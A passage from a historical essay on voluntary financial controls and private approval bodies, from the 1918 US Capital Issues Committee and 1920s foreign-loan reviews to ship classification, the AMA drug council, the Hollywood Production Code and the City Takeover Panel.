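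State and city bonds followed the same route but faced a stricter test: the committee asked whether the spending was absolutely necessary for the health and welfare of the community. It had no authority over a city's budget, so it had to argue its case to the officials. Warburg testified that several municipalities had postponed bonds after such discussions, particularly those that had not yet committed themselves. The Capital Issues Committee (1918) reported that in March the mayor of Philadelphia and two colleagues offered to go through the city's entire budget with it, item by item. So many applications were for school buildings that the superintendent of schools in Richmond, Virginia, agreed to spend half of each week in Washington advising on them.

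### Exchanges and bankers

The New York Stock Exchange resolved not to list any new issue covered by the scheme without the committee's approval. Philadelphia's exchange adopted a resolution in almost the same words. These conditions were firm but less restrictive than London's rule, which had barred the exchange's members from dealing in unapproved securities. The American resolutions only kept such securities from being listed.

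Dealers could still sell a bond to investors, so the resolution of the Investment Bankers Association of America was probably more important. The association's governors declared that no member should buy, sell or offer a security covered by the committee's rules until the committee had approved it. But the declaration was only "the sense of this board", and the text that Curtiss reproduces mentions no penalty for a member who ignored it.

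The American Bankers Association, which spoke for ordinary banks, only recommended that its members give the Capital Issues Committee their hearty support. The committee released both associations' resolutions on 9 March in its *Statement for the Press* (1918). Later that month it also had the support of the Associated Advertising Clubs of the World, which had begun to discourage advertisements that worked against the committee's aims.

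A company without approval therefore could not list its securities on the exchange or, if the association's members kept to the declaration, sell them through the country's established bond dealers. It could still use a dealer outside the association or sell to the public through its own salesmen. McAdoo recognised this difficulty and told the House committee that a licence suited the United States because it had "a vast number of independent banks and private banking firms".

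### What the committee approved

Between 12 January and 28 March 1918 the committee decided on 157 issues worth about $300 million. It approved roughly 93% of that amount, but most of it was refinancing. Only $66.9 million of the total was new money, and the committee approved 69% of that.

| New money, 12 January to 28 March 1918 | Submitted | Approved | Share approved | New issues "last year" |
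|---|---|---|---|---|
| States and cities | $22.1m | $15.8m | 72% | $47.4m |
| Public utilities | $25.7m | $22.7m | 88% | $86.1m |
| Industrial companies | $19.2m | $7.9m | 41% | $212.7m |
| All | $66.9m | $46.3m | 69% | $346.2m |

The percentages and the total for "last year" are calculated from the committee's figures, which are rounded here. The committee was strict with industrial companies and lenient with utilities, many of which supplied power to war factories.

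The last column presumably covers about the same weeks of 1917. If so, new issues had fallen by some $300 million, and formal refusals and reductions accounted for only $20.6 million of that. The rest of the fall came from issues that never reached a decision. Some companies dropped or postponed their plans because they expected a refusal or wanted to help, and others sold securities without applying. Many probably did not try to sell, because investors were hardly buying. McAdoo described a successful power company that had the committee's approval and still sold less than a fifth of its issue.

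In a letter of 20 March, the Capital Issues Committee (1918) wrote that a statistical report would not reflect its real work unless it included issues that it had discouraged or postponed. Under instructions from later that month, kept in the files of the Federal Reserve Board (1918), members and sub-committees were to fill out a card for each issue they had persuaded an applicant to postpone. The cards might have made it possible to separate the effect of persuasion from that of an inactive market, but the March figures include only three informal postponements, worth $2.8 million.

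### The licence that Congress left out

McAdoo wanted to make the scheme compulsory. The War Finance Corporation bill, which he explained to the House committee on 18 February 1918, would have created a government corporation to lend to war industries and license new securities. Under section 7, anyone selling an issue of more than $100,000 would have had to follow the corporation's rules and, where those rules required it, get a licence. Section 8 set a penalty of a $5,000 fine, four years in prison, or both.

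He argued that it was unfair for a patriotic citizen who submitted his plans to suffer for it while a less scrupulous one went ahead. He compared the licence with the military draft, which had replaced a volunteer army so that everyone shared the burden. Warburg was more optimistic about cooperation but still wanted "some big stick in the background". He had in mind the promoters of doubtful oil ventures, who were absorbing a great deal of money and did not care what the committee told them. When a congressman asked about such a power in peacetime, Warburg called it undesirable paternalism.

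The Act that became law on 5 April kept the corporation and its loans. Anyone who lied to obtain a loan faced up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the final text agreed by negotiators from both chambers (House of Representatives, *War Finance Corporation*, 1918). The Act also gave the Capital Issues Committee a legal basis and lowered its threshold for company issues to $100,000. According to Markham, the President chose the new committee's seven members with the Senate's consent. They took over from the Federal Reserve Board's committee in May (National Archives, *Guide to Federal Records*).

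But Congress had left out the licence, so although the Act made the committee official, a company could still sell bonds without its approval. *Liberty Bonds as Investments*, a newspaper report of July 1918, noted that the committee could pass judgement on issues above the threshold but had "no power of compulsion". A bank that hoped to borrow from the new corporation may have been reluctant to handle unapproved bonds, though the final text did not make such loans depend on the committee's approval of the bank's other business.

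### Fraud and the end of the American committee

The oil promoters who worried Warburg were part of a much larger trade. Millions of Americans had bought Liberty bonds, the government's war loans, and salesmen were persuading them to swap the bonds for worthless shares. At a conference the committee called in July 1918, Richard Morse of the Investment Bankers' Association estimated that promoters had sold between $250 million and $500 million of fraudulent securities within a year, none of which had gone before the committee. Another speaker said victims paid for 80 to 90% of such securities with Liberty bonds.

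At the pace of early 1918, applicants would have submitted about $320 million of new money to the committee in a year. By Morse's estimate, dishonest promoters raised a comparable sum. The estimate deserves some suspicion, since Morse's members competed with the promoters for investors' savings. The year he covered also began months before the committee existed, and some of the frauds may have been too small to fall under its rules. Even so, the resolutions of the exchanges and bankers did little to restrain promoters who used neither.

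Publicity was the strongest tool the committee had. The conference agreed to set up a national vigilance committee of bankers and businessmen to investigate fraudulent issues and warn small investors. Markham writes that the committee reviewing offerings also began to consider whether they were fraudulent, a question it had originally avoided. This review could help only with promoters who applied.

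The committee suspended its work on 31 December 1918. Its chairman, Charles Hamlin, said that legitimate business could now look after itself, but that the government should restrain the sale of worthless securities "in times of peace as well as in war" (Morning Oregonian's *U. S. Capital Issues Committee to Quit* (1918)). The committee claimed that schools were opening to train salesmen in fraudulent promotion. McAdoo's successor, Carter Glass, promised to ask Congress for a law immediately and warned that he might have to recall the committee in the meantime. President Wilson formally closed the committee by proclamation on 30 August 1919 (Morrill 1935). Congress did not act, and federal review of new securities did not return until the Securities Act of 1933.

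### How much was patriotism?

Patriotism explains some of the compliance. Companies flooded McAdoo with inquiries before any exchange or bankers' association required approval. Prominent bankers served on the committee's advisory body without pay. In Britain, Baldwin thanked the Stock Exchange for its loyalty throughout the war, though it had accepted the Treasury's rule to reopen.

American companies also had little to lose by cooperating. A decision took four days, and an honest company had a good chance of approval. A company that postponed its bonds often gave up very little, because few people would have bought them. The threat of a law was also real, because the licensing bill was before Congress while the associations were deciding what to do. The investment bankers endorsed the purpose of that bill and the voluntary scheme at the same time. All these motives favored cooperation during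 the same few months, so we can't tell from the American record how much each contributed.

Britain's longer experience is a better guide. Members of the London Exchange welcomed the rule in January 1915, but their support weakened as outside firms took the business they had given up, the same unfairness that McAdoo described. By 1918 the Exchange's governing committee wanted a law that would bind everyone, though Swinson concludes that many of its members would have preferred no controls at all.

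Promoters who evaded the American committee also appealed to patriotism. According to the July 1918 conference, they were telling wage earners that the government needed oil and coal, and that a patriotic citizen would lend the promoters money for new wells and mines.

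## What happened when governments tried the same method in peacetime?

Less than three years after President Wilson closed the wartime committee, the US State Department began a narrower review, covering only new bonds that foreign borrowers sold in the United States. President Harding had told a group of bankers that their foreign loans could cause diplomatic trouble by paying for armies and monopolies or by interfering with the debts that other governments owed the United States. According to Time, the bankers agreed to tell the department about planned loans in advance.

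Not every bank seems to have understood this, so the department published its request on 3 March 1922. It asked American firms to report the foreign loans they were planning. Bankers could write to ask whether the department objected to a loan, and it would try to answer. The department admitted that it could not require anyone to consult it, but "in view of the possible national interests involved" it wanted the chance to tell underwriters if it objected. It would not judge whether a loan was a good investment, and it asked bankers not to mention its attitude in a prospectus. The Evening Post's *American Foreign Loans* (1922), a cable to New Zealand, relayed the assumption that the government wanted to stop loans to governments it did not recognise.

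New York's bond trade was well suited to this method. Thomas Lamont, a partner in J. P. Morgan & Co., described how the trade worked in the Senate Finance Committee's *Sale of Foreign Bonds or Securities in the United States* (1931). A small group of houses bought an issue from the foreign government, and several hundred other firms, sometimes as many as 1,000, then sold it around the country. Belgium borrowed a total of $260 million through Morgan and dealt only with Morgan and one partner bank. The department therefore had to persuade only the few houses that bought directly from governments, and it could hardly miss an issue that hundreds of firms were advertising.

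### How "no objection" became approval

In June 1922 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes cabled the American minister in Belgrade about a loan to the Kingdom of the Serbs, Croats and Slovenes, later Yugoslavia. He told the minister to inform the kingdom's government that Washington had "no objection" to $25 million, but that any further sum would need separate consideration (Hughes 1922, *The Secretary of State to the Minister*). This approval was much like a licence with an upper limit.

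Even bankers who cared nothing about diplomacy had a practical reason to wait for a letter of "no objection". The New Republic's *Should Investment Be Regulated?*, an article defending the practice, pointed out that nobody could fine or jail a banker for ignoring the department. But if the government announced that a loan was contrary to public policy, investors might not buy the bonds, and the underwriter could be left holding them. The letter removed that risk.

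President Coolidge told reporters, in remarks reproduced by the American Presidency Project, that in peacetime Americans could technically lend where they liked, but that private interests did not usually make large loans to foreign governments unless they knew Washington had no objection. In 1928 creditors of the Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to use the State Department's review of foreign loans to collect a debt. They wrote to the department that the state had defaulted on about $380,000, and asked it to take their claim into account before deciding its attitude to the state's next bond issue.

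### Objections and their results

The department rarely announced an objection. The New Republic wrote that the policy worked mostly out of public view, because bankers were unlikely to propose a loan they expected the government to denounce.

The State Department objected to a private loan to a Greek government that Washington did not recognise (*Objections by the Department of State to a private loan*). In 1926 it also opposed German borrowing in the United States that would have financed credits to the Soviet Union (*Disapproval of flotation in the United States of German loans*). The department opposed private loans to Italy until Italy had settled its war debt to the United States (the State Department files these papers under "Objection"). Immediately after Italy settled, J. P. Morgan organised a syndicate of 1,000 banks that lent it $100 million, Time reported. This is probably the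 policy's clearest success. Italy may have had other reasons to settle, but the timing suggests that it wanted the loan and could not easily have raised as much elsewhere.

France held out for longer. In early 1927 a delegation of financiers asked Hughes's successor, Frank Kellogg, to lift the embargo on loans to French borrowers, but the administration refused until the French parliament ratified a debt agreement. According to the Press Association's *Loans to France*, the bankers complained about having lent American money to London at 5%, presumably because London could relend it to the French at a higher rate. Later that year the department allowed a loan that only refinanced old French debt.

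None of this was meant to limit total lending. German borrowers raised $15 million in the United States in 1924 and about $226 million in 1925, by the State Department's count in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Germany (Schurman)* (1926).

### Potash and coffee

Late in 1925 the department refused two loans because it believed the borrowers were keeping prices high for American buyers. Both borrowers went to London for the money instead.

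The German Potash Syndicate sold potash, a fertiliser for which American farmers depended mostly on imports. It had agreed with the French producers to divide the world market, and *Time* put the German share of American sales at 65%. The bank Lee, Higginson & Company planned to sell $26 million of the syndicate's bonds in the United States. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of Commerce (Hoover)*, the Secretary of State suggested to Herbert Hoover that the syndicate's wish for a loan might be an occasion to ask for assurances about prices. Assistant Secretary Harrison then wrote to the bank. His letter, *The Secretary of State to Lee, Higginson & Company*, called the syndicate monopolistic and asked what the syndicate would promise about restricting production.

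Washington in the end turned down the American part of the loan. London had expected to take about £2 million of the bonds but took £5 million, and subscribers applied so fast that the lists closed within minutes (The Spectator's *An Exceptional Loan* (1925)). At about $4.86 to the pound, the extra £3 million was worth $14.6 million, a little over half of what New York was to have supplied. The refusal therefore did not stop the loan, though it may have left the syndicate with less money than it wanted, at least for a time. The bonds were secured on the syndicate's sales abroad, including those to American farmers.

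The coffee case was similar. In November 1925 the New York bank Speyer & Co. asked the State Department for its "no objection" to a loan of $25 million to $35 million for São Paulo, where growers and the state had organised to support the price of coffee. In *Speyer & Co. to the Secretary of State*, the bank gave its assurance that the money was not for "valorization", or holding a crop off the market to raise its price. But the bonds were to be secured on a tax on each bag of coffee carried by rail, and the department disapproved.

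By 23 December São Paulo had borrowed £10 million from London bankers, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Tense Trade Rivalry* (1926). That was about $49 million, well above the sum it had sought in New York. Hoover responded by calling on American buyers to combine against foreign monopolies. In June 1926 the London bank Lazard Brothers offered £4 million of São Paulo coffee bonds to the British public, and people in the market believed investors had applied for 15 to 20 times that amount (The Spectator, *New Capital Successes*, 1926).

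So the usual account of these two loans is right that the borrowers raised the money abroad. The policy cost American bankers their commissions. Lamont told the Senate committee that the gross commission on Argentine bonds, shared among all the firms that sold them, ran from 3¼% to 4%. At similar rates, the São Paulo loan would have brought American firms roughly $1 million.

American investors may have been lucky to miss the São Paulo coffee loan. By 1944 the bonds were paying almost no interest, and an MP wanted controls on the British houses that had sold them. The Chancellor replied that it would be unreasonable to blame those houses for a loan made in 1926 (Hansard, 1944). The State Department had never claimed to judge whether São Paulo would pay, so it can take no credit for any losses Americans avoided.

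### Senator Glass and the officials

As Treasury Secretary in 1919, Carter Glass had promised to ask Congress for a law on securities. In 1927, as a senator, he attacked the State Department for reviewing foreign loans without such a law. He asked what clause of the Constitution or what statute allowed it to examine private business deals, and who in the department had any experience of judging credit. He argued that if the department vetoed one banking group's loan but passed a rival's, the first group would have good reason to complain, and so would the foreign government seeking the loan. He trusted Kellogg personally but thought that a later official might abuse the power and cause a scandal. He came close to suggesting that the department was already using it to put pressure on France in a tariff dispute.

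Kellogg answered that the department looked only at the diplomatic side of a loan, and that it did not "approve" loans but only objected to some. This accurately described the letters, but Coolidge had been less careful. In the Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, January 22, 1926* (1926), he said the administration's policy was "to refuse to approve" loans that supported foreign trade monopolies.

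Glass also worried that investors would mistake the department's consent for a guarantee of the borrower's credit. Officials had seen this danger by March 1923. When a New York bond house disclosed that month that the department had passed a $50 million German issue, they complained that such decisions should stay secret, because the department never vouched for a loan's financial soundness (New Zealand Herald's *Loan for Germany* (1923)). But secrecy could do little once the practice was well known. If bankers rarely sold a large foreign loan without the department's consent, an investor could infer consent from the bonds being on sale.

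Kellogg also defended the review by arguing that Congress might hand the work to a commission if the department stopped. At least one congressman, Emanuel Celler of New York, did want more supervision. While American bankers were negotiating a $60 million loan to Romania, he proposed a special committee aimed at supervising all foreign loans. The Jewish Daily Bulletin reported Kellogg as saying that those bankers had not approached the department. Critics could therefore object both that the review had no legal basis and that bankers were free to ignore it.

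The New Republic was not much troubled by the legal point, since a government may surely state its opinion of a loan, but it doubted the department's tests. The department had passed a recent Prussian loan on the assurance that Prussia would spend the money productively. Such an assurance is hard to enforce, because a government that borrows for a railway can move its own money from the railway to something else.

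The practice continued after Glass attacked it, although some observers had told Time that the attack was enough to end it, because it had reminded bankers that what they did voluntarily had become "a habit with the effect of a law". In the summer of 1928 Speyer was still writing to the State Department about São Paulo. *Speyer & Co. to the Assistant Secretary of State (White)* shows that the bank told the department it had cut the American part of a new loan from $25 million to $15 million, and that the money would go on waterworks, sewers and a railway.

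### The Bank of England's embargo

The Bank of England asked for much more than the State Department did. From 1924 it discouraged foreign bond issues in London in general. Its stated aim was to protect the pound while gold was tending to leave the country. Its Governor, Montagu Norman, had no legal power over the merchant banks that brought out foreign loans, and he told them privately what he wanted. These banks earned much of their income by guaranteeing bills of exchange, short-term debts that financed trade. A bill was worth more if the Bank of England was willing to buy it, so the merchant banks had good reason not to annoy Norman.

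Atkin (1970), in *Official Regulation of British Overseas Investment, 1914–1931*, noted that earlier writers had said much about British controls after 1931 but little about earlier ones. One of the exceptions, *Borrowing and business in Australia*, calls the embargo "unpopular and ineffective". The issuing houses could not hold back every kind of foreign issue, and British investors could buy foreign securities privately. Buying a bond in New York sent money out of Britain, as did subscribing to a new foreign issue in London.

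The embargo also had effects the Bank presumably did not intend. Because the houses were rationing issues, people in London looked harder at every overseas borrower, including Australia, whose government bonds had privileged status as investments for British trusts. According to *Borrowing and business in Australia*, the resulting criticism pushed Australian governments to set up a Loan Council to coordinate their borrowing. Australia also turned to New York. Morgan's first loan for Australia on the list of postwar American loans that Lamont gave the Senate committee was in July 1925, while the embargo was in force, and by May 1928 the total had reached $165 million. The dates don't prove that the embargo sent Australia to Morgan, particularly as the borrowing continued after it ended, but a borrower that London was discouraging could plainly raise money in New York.

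The Bank lifted the embargo towards the end of 1925, at about the time that Washington was refusing the potash and coffee loans. This was bad timing for Hoover, because borrowers could get around either government's restrictions by going to the other country's market. The reverse happened in 1926, when Britain tried to attach political conditions to a loan for Brazil and the Brazilians borrowed in the United States.

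Capital flow figures are only a rough measure of what the embargo achieved. *The End of Global Capital Flows During the Great Depression* (2016) dates the peak of both British and American capital exports to 1927. So British lending rose after the embargo ended, as one would expect if the embargo had held some of it back. But American lending peaked in the same year without such a change in policy, so much of the British rise may have had the same cause as the American one.

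Britain tried again after it left the gold standard in 1931. Officials announced an unofficial embargo on sending capital abroad and warned that anyone who bought foreign securities was "deliberately adding to the country's difficulties" (*Guarding National Interests*). The government also targeted the private purchases that had weakened the earlier embargo. In May 1933 the Chancellor, Neville Chamberlain, asked people not to buy large blocks of securities from foreign owners for resale in Britain. He did not define "large", as a statute would have had to, and instead asked anyone in doubt to consult the Treasury. Within weeks he had to write to the chairman of the Stock Exchange to clear up misunderstandings. When a minister explained this to Parliament, an MP immediately asked whether the letter extended the embargo to purchases of any size (Hansard, 1933).

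### Lenders' committees during the Korean War

The American government tried to restrain domestic lending again in 1951. The Korean War had pushed up prices, and the Defense Production Act of 1950, an emergency economic law, allowed businesses to make voluntary agreements that served the war effort. On 9 March the Federal Reserve began the Voluntary Credit Restraint Program, under which lenders were to finance defence and other essential needs and refuse other loans. The emergency was much smaller than in 1918, though the country was not quite at peace.

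Oliver Powell, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, chaired the national committee and described its work to Congress a year later. *Statement of Oliver S. Powell* (1952) lists the trades represented on the committee as commercial banks, life insurers, investment bankers, savings banks, and savings and loan associations, each of which had its own regional committees. The national committee set policy. A lender unsure about a loan could ask a regional committee whether it was "in harmony" with the program, but did not have to follow the committee's answer.

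The program covered about 60,000 lenders, so there was no chokepoint in the ordinary sense. The committees instead tried to get every lender to apply one standard. This was difficult because the first version was so vague that one critic said, "You could drive a truck through it anywhere." In response, the committees issued bulletins on particular kinds of credit, such as loans for inventories and plant expansion, and later published digests of their opinions.

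State and city bonds needed a different procedure. A city normally advertised its bonds and took sealed bids from many dealers on a single day, and it made no sense for every dealer to ask a committee about the same bonds. The Director of Defense Mobilization, Charles E. Wilson, therefore wrote to governors, mayors and finance officers, asking them to submit their plans themselves. A dealer could then find out before the auction whether the committee had objected, and decide not to bid if it had. Powell said that states and cities had submitted a very high percentage of their offerings. In December 1951 the executive board of the Municipal Finance Officers Association endorsed the program's principles and urged its members to keep cooperating, which was more support than borrowers had given any of the earlier schemes.

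The committees found $456 million of loans and securities not in harmony with the program, out of a total in the billions. Powell thought it "probable" that the lender or other inquirer complied in most of these cases. But outside the municipal field, the committees saw only doubtful cases that somebody chose to bring to them. A lender who meant to make an inessential loan did not have to ask, and Powell did not claim to know how many such loans there were. He also said that nobody could measure the loans that borrowers had decided not to apply for.

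His other evidence is only suggestive. Individual banks had reported refusing or postponing inessential loans worth $7 million, $10 million and $27 million. Lending by the larger banks fell in the first two months of 1952, after rising by $900 million in the same months of 1951. But Time had reported the committee's creation alongside a Federal Reserve policy change that reduced support for government bonds. Such a change tends to raise interest rates for everyone, which may explain much of the fall in lending. The Federal Reserve's chairman told Congress in May 1951 that issuers had withdrawn, postponed or revised some plans for new securities, but that the total volume was still very large.

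The government also worked against its own program. Powell complained that federal public housing would lead cities to borrow $800 million in 1952, and that federal support for veterans' mortgages was drawing in still more money. Meanwhile the Treasury had asked the committees to help finance the budget deficit by steering savings away from less essential borrowers and into government securities, much as McAdoo had wanted in 1918.

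The program ended later in 1952, after little more than a year. Bank lending was already falling by then, so lenders had less to restrain. They had also been giving up profitable customers for a goal that mattered less as inflation eased. They had joined despite antitrust fears, though the Attorney General had approved the plan.

### How long compliance lasted

The Bank of England's first embargo lasted less than two years, and the lenders' program lasted little more than one. The State Department's review lasted far longer. Bankers were still reporting their plans more than six years after the request of March 1922, and the practice faded only when American long-term lending abroad practically stopped after 1931, leaving little to review.

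The cost of complying probably explains most of the difference. The State Department usually asked bankers only for a letter, and they could easily bear the occasional lost loan during the largest foreign lending boom New York had seen. The Bank of England asked merchant banks to give up a large part of their ordinary business, and the committees of 1951 asked lenders to turn away good customers in a boom.

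It also mattered who took the lost business. London Stock Exchange members had resented losing wartime business to outside brokers in their own city. The potash and coffee loans, however, went to firms in another country. An American bank that obeyed the State Department lost a commission, but no New York rival gained it, so the bank had less reason to regret obeying.

Congress eventually made one part of the policy law. In March 1934 a Dutch syndicate invited New York banks to join a loan to the French treasury. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau advised the banks that such loans would go against the sentiment of the administration and apparently of Congress (*Loan Disapproved*). The Senate had already passed a bill by Hiram Johnson of California prohibiting loans to governments that had defaulted on their debts to the United States, and it became law that April.

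## Can private approval bodies last for decades without legal power?

The peacetime limits on lending mostly ended within two years, but several private approval bodies have lasted a generation or longer. In the four cases below, an industry or profession wrote its own rules, and intermediaries, of a different kind in each case, turned away those who ignored them.

| Approval body | Applicants | Intermediary | What the intermediary withheld | Period without a general law behind it |
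|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship classification societies | Shipowners | Marine insurers | Cover at normal rates | From 1764; partly backed by law today |
| Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry | Drug makers | Medical journals | Advertising space | 1905–1955 |
| Production Code Administration | Film producers | Cinemas owned by the studios | The best screens | 1934–1968 |
| Takeover Panel | Companies bidding for others | Stock Exchange and City firms | Share listings and advice | 1968–2006 |

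### Ships and marine insurers

An insurer in eighteenth-century London had no easy way to find out whether a ship was sound. He could examine it himself or rely on what others told him, according to a University of Oxford case study of Lloyd's Register. Customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house, where insurers and merchants did business, therefore formed a society to grade ships. The Science Museum Group's *Lloyd's Register of Shipping* dates the society's first printed register to 1764. According to the University of Greenwich, the society graded the hull A, E, I, O or U and the equipment G, M or B, for good, middling or bad, so a ship marked AG was in excellent condition.

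The society had no clear rules for grading ships, and its inconsistent grades caused friction between shipowners and underwriters. A competing register appeared in 1799, and the rivalry nearly bankrupted both. They merged in 1834, published rules for surveying ships the next year and employed full-time surveyors. This account comes from IMarEST (2024), a professional body for marine engineers. According to a short history by Codie, the government had refused to fund a better system, so shipowners paid for a role in running it. Owners and underwriters then elected equal numbers to the committee, and most of the income came from surveys sold to owners rather than lists sold to underwriters. That income paid for more thorough inspections, but it also made the society depend on the people whose ships it graded.

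By the early 1880s Lloyd's Register classed almost half of the world's shipping, according to West Pacific Marine's *The Evolution of Classification Societies*. There are now more than 50 classification societies. The members of the main international association say they class over 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

An owner today usually hires a society before building starts. The society checks the plans, and its surveyors inspect the ship during construction and at intervals throughout its service. Societies no longer give letter grades, and a ship is either in class or out of it. A standard London policy on the ship itself ends automatically if the ship loses its class. Under the standard clause in cargo insurance, the agreed premium applies only to goods on ships that a recognised society has classed, and the owner of goods on any other ship has to negotiate separate terms.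 Lenders and charterers also look at a ship's class (Livingstone, 2023, *The Evolution of Class*), so an unclassed ship is hard to finance or hire out.

The case of the *Nicholas H* in 1986 illustrates both the sanction and its main weakness. The ship was carrying lead and zinc when cracks appeared in its hull. A surveyor from its Japanese classification society at first called for permanent repairs, which would have required a dry dock. The shipowner objected to the expense, the surveyor settled for temporary welding, and the ship sailed. The welds cracked within a day or so, and about a week later the ship sank with a cargo worth roughly $6 million. The cargo's owners recovered only $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability was limited by law, so they sued the society. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords held that the society had owed them no duty of care.

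Insurers have not always been strict either. In the late 1980s they competed so hard that premiums fell far below what they needed to cover claims, and they lost heavily on substandard ships that complacent societies had left in class. When the London market later tried to tighten its standard policy terms, shipowners objected, and many commentators called the attempt a public relations disaster. The law article *Navigating a Risk-Filled Sea* (2020) was still examining whether different arrangements between owners, insurers and societies would give them stronger incentives to reduce risk.

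Classification has survived these failures partly because insurers have nothing better. They would have to inspect the ships themselves, at much greater cost, if nobody else did it. Governments have also come to rely on the societies. Many appoint them to carry out official inspections, and since 1998 the main international safety convention has required large ships to meet a recognised society's standards or equivalent national ones. (Governments have since used shipowners' need for insurance for a quite different purpose, to enforce a price cap on Russian oil.)

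### Drug makers and medical journals

According to the University of Pittsburgh, only a few of some 250 American medical journals refused advertisements for patent medicines in 1905. These were branded remedies with secret ingredients and extravagant claims. Even journals published by doctors' associations relied partly on income from these advertisements. That year the American Medical Association (AMA) set up its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry. Fishbein, who edited the AMA's *Journal* for many years, wrote that the Council's main purpose was initially to advise the editor on which medicines to advertise.

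A company that wanted to advertise a drug in the *Journal* submitted it to the Council with details of its contents. The American Medical Association (AMA) soon needed a laboratory to check whether the contents matched the maker's description. The AMA's *The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines* lists the Council's rules, which covered a drug's composition and identification, false claims about its origin, unwarranted claims about its effects, and advertising. Each year the Council published the drugs it had accepted in *New and Nonofficial Remedies*. "Nonofficial" meant the drug was not in the national pharmacopoeia, the official list of standard medicines.

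The Council also published its reasons for refusing drugs. The ninth edition of the American Medical Association's *Propaganda for Reform* included an index to articles on products the Council had not accepted, so a doctor could look up a refused drug almost as easily as an accepted one. For a company that sold mainly through doctors, this publicity may have been worse than losing the advertisement.

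The Council could withdraw its acceptance. Between the wars, *Time* reported, the Council struck several preparations of ergot, a drug used in childbirth, from its list because it believed they contained substances produced by decay. A dean of pharmacy at Columbia University had been campaigning against impure ergot from Russia and Poland. The makers of the removed preparations could no longer advertise them in the *Journal*.

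The AMA had no chokepoint when it began, since a company it refused could buy space in nearly any other journal. To create one, it set up an advertising bureau for state medical journals that took only accepted products, and it introduced students to the Council's choices. A 1914 handbook of useful drugs, listed among the Council's publications in The Online Books Page's *More about Council on Drugs (American Medical Association)*, was meant for teachers and for the boards that examined new doctors. But a refused company could still advertise in newspapers and independent journals, or send salesmen to doctors' offices.

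The AMA was both an approval body and an intermediary, so it lost advertising income whenever its Council rejected a drug. It accepted that loss for half a century. George Simmons, who ran the association and edited the *Journal* until 1924, was an outspoken opponent of the drug companies' sales methods, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*. In 1955 the AMA stopped requiring the Council's acceptance for advertisements, and its advertising income grew quickly afterward. Some of that growth would have come anyway, because drug companies had many new products to promote.

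By then the government already licensed new drugs. Since 1938 federal law had required makers to submit evidence of safety before selling them, which made the Council look less necessary. But Congress did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962, so doctors went seven years without the Council's independent check on claims of effectiveness.

### Films and the studios' cinemas

Hollywood's leading studios adopted a code of decency in 1930 but enforced it weakly. According to Today in Civil Liberties History, that changed in June 1934, when the studios and the main cinema chains, most of which the studios owned, agreed not to show any film without a seal of approval. The studios also agreed to fine any member $25,000 for releasing a film without one.

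The studios acted because Catholics were organising a boycott. Supporters of the Legion of Decency, a Catholic campaign, signed a pledge to stay away from offensive films, and some collected signatures from people queuing outside cinemas. *Variety*, the film trade newspaper, warned that half of the country's 20 million Catholics might join. Reason's history of the episode notes that nobody could count the signers precisely or check whether they kept their word, but waiting to find out was too risky for the studios.

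Producers dealt with the Production Code Administration, an office under Joseph Breen, from the script onwards. Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office* quotes a letter Breen wrote in August 1939 to Harry Cohn, the head of Columbia Pictures, about the draft script that became *His Girl Friday*, a new version of *The Front Page*. Breen found the script largely acceptable under the Code and reasonably safe from "political censor boards", but he listed some exceptions and warned of possible trouble with the British censors. His office was therefore offering producers a service as well as restricting them, because changing a line in a script was far cheaper than reshooting it.

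Few finished films had to be refused under this procedure, because studios rewrote or abandoned projects earlier. For example, Mae West's character got married at the end of *Belle of the Nineties* (1934), and MGM waited 12 years to film *The Postman Always Rings Twice*, a novel about adultery and murder, according to Time.

The Production Code Administration dealt with more than 6,000 feature films in almost 15 years, or about 400 a year. In a booklet from the late 1940s, it wrote that very few producers of English-language films shown in American cinemas did without its services. It also insisted that the work was "purely voluntary" and that nobody had to submit a film. This was legally true, but a producer without its seal lost access to the most important cinemas. The Administration's *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)* put American cinema admissions at more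 than 85 million a week.

In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the Supreme Court noted that the five largest studios had interests in only about 17% of American cinemas. But in the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, at least 70% of the first-run cinemas, which showed new films before anyone else, were affiliated with those studios. Thirty-eight of those cities had no independent first-run cinema. An unapproved film could still be shown, but usually in smaller cinemas with lower ticket prices.

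The arrangement held even though studios that owned cinemas had to turn away their own unapproved films as well as their rivals'. Each studio needed the others' films to fill its cinemas and the others' cinemas to reach the whole country. If a studio had broken the rule, its rivals would have refused to show the film, and it would have risked the boycott that all of them feared. Independent producers had more reason to complain, because they had to show their scripts to an office that their largest competitors financed.

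The 1948 decision ended this mutual dependence. The Court found that the studios had restrained competition, and over the next decade they had to sell their cinemas. The new owners had no films of their own to protect and were losing customers to television, so they were more willing to show a film without a seal if it would sell tickets. In 1952 the Court gave films constitutional protection as speech. This weakened the public censors, which in turn weakened one of the main reasons for wanting Breen's advice.

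In 1953 United Artists, a distributor that owned no cinemas, released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction, after Breen's office had refused it a seal, and the film made money. Two years later it did the same with *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict. The industry changed the Code in 1956 to allow films about drugs, and replaced it with age ratings in 1968. The Code had lasted 34 years, but for roughly the last 15 a producer with a good film and an independent distributor could do without a seal.

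### Takeover bids in the City of London

Britain's Takeover Panel, founded in 1968, decided whether a company trying to buy another was treating shareholders fairly, but did not approve or reject the takeover itself. It applied a code that banks, insurers, pension funds and other City institutions had written. A bidder or its bank could ask the Panel's staff for a ruling at any time. Either could appeal the ruling to the Panel itself, and in disciplinary cases to a separate appeal committee.

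The Takeover Panel's *The City Code on Take-overs and Mergers* (1969) set out the penalties for breaking the Code. The Panel would first censure an offender privately or publicly. In a serious case it would try to stop the offender from working on takeovers, which required other bodies' help. The Stock Exchange agreed to treat the Panel's findings as proof of a breach and could then suspend or expel a member. The Issuing Houses Association, which represented the banks that managed bids, planned to take similar powers, though an expelled bank could legally stay in business. The Panel could also ask the Exchange to suspend trading in a company's shares, or to refuse a quotation for the new shares a bidder meant to pay with.

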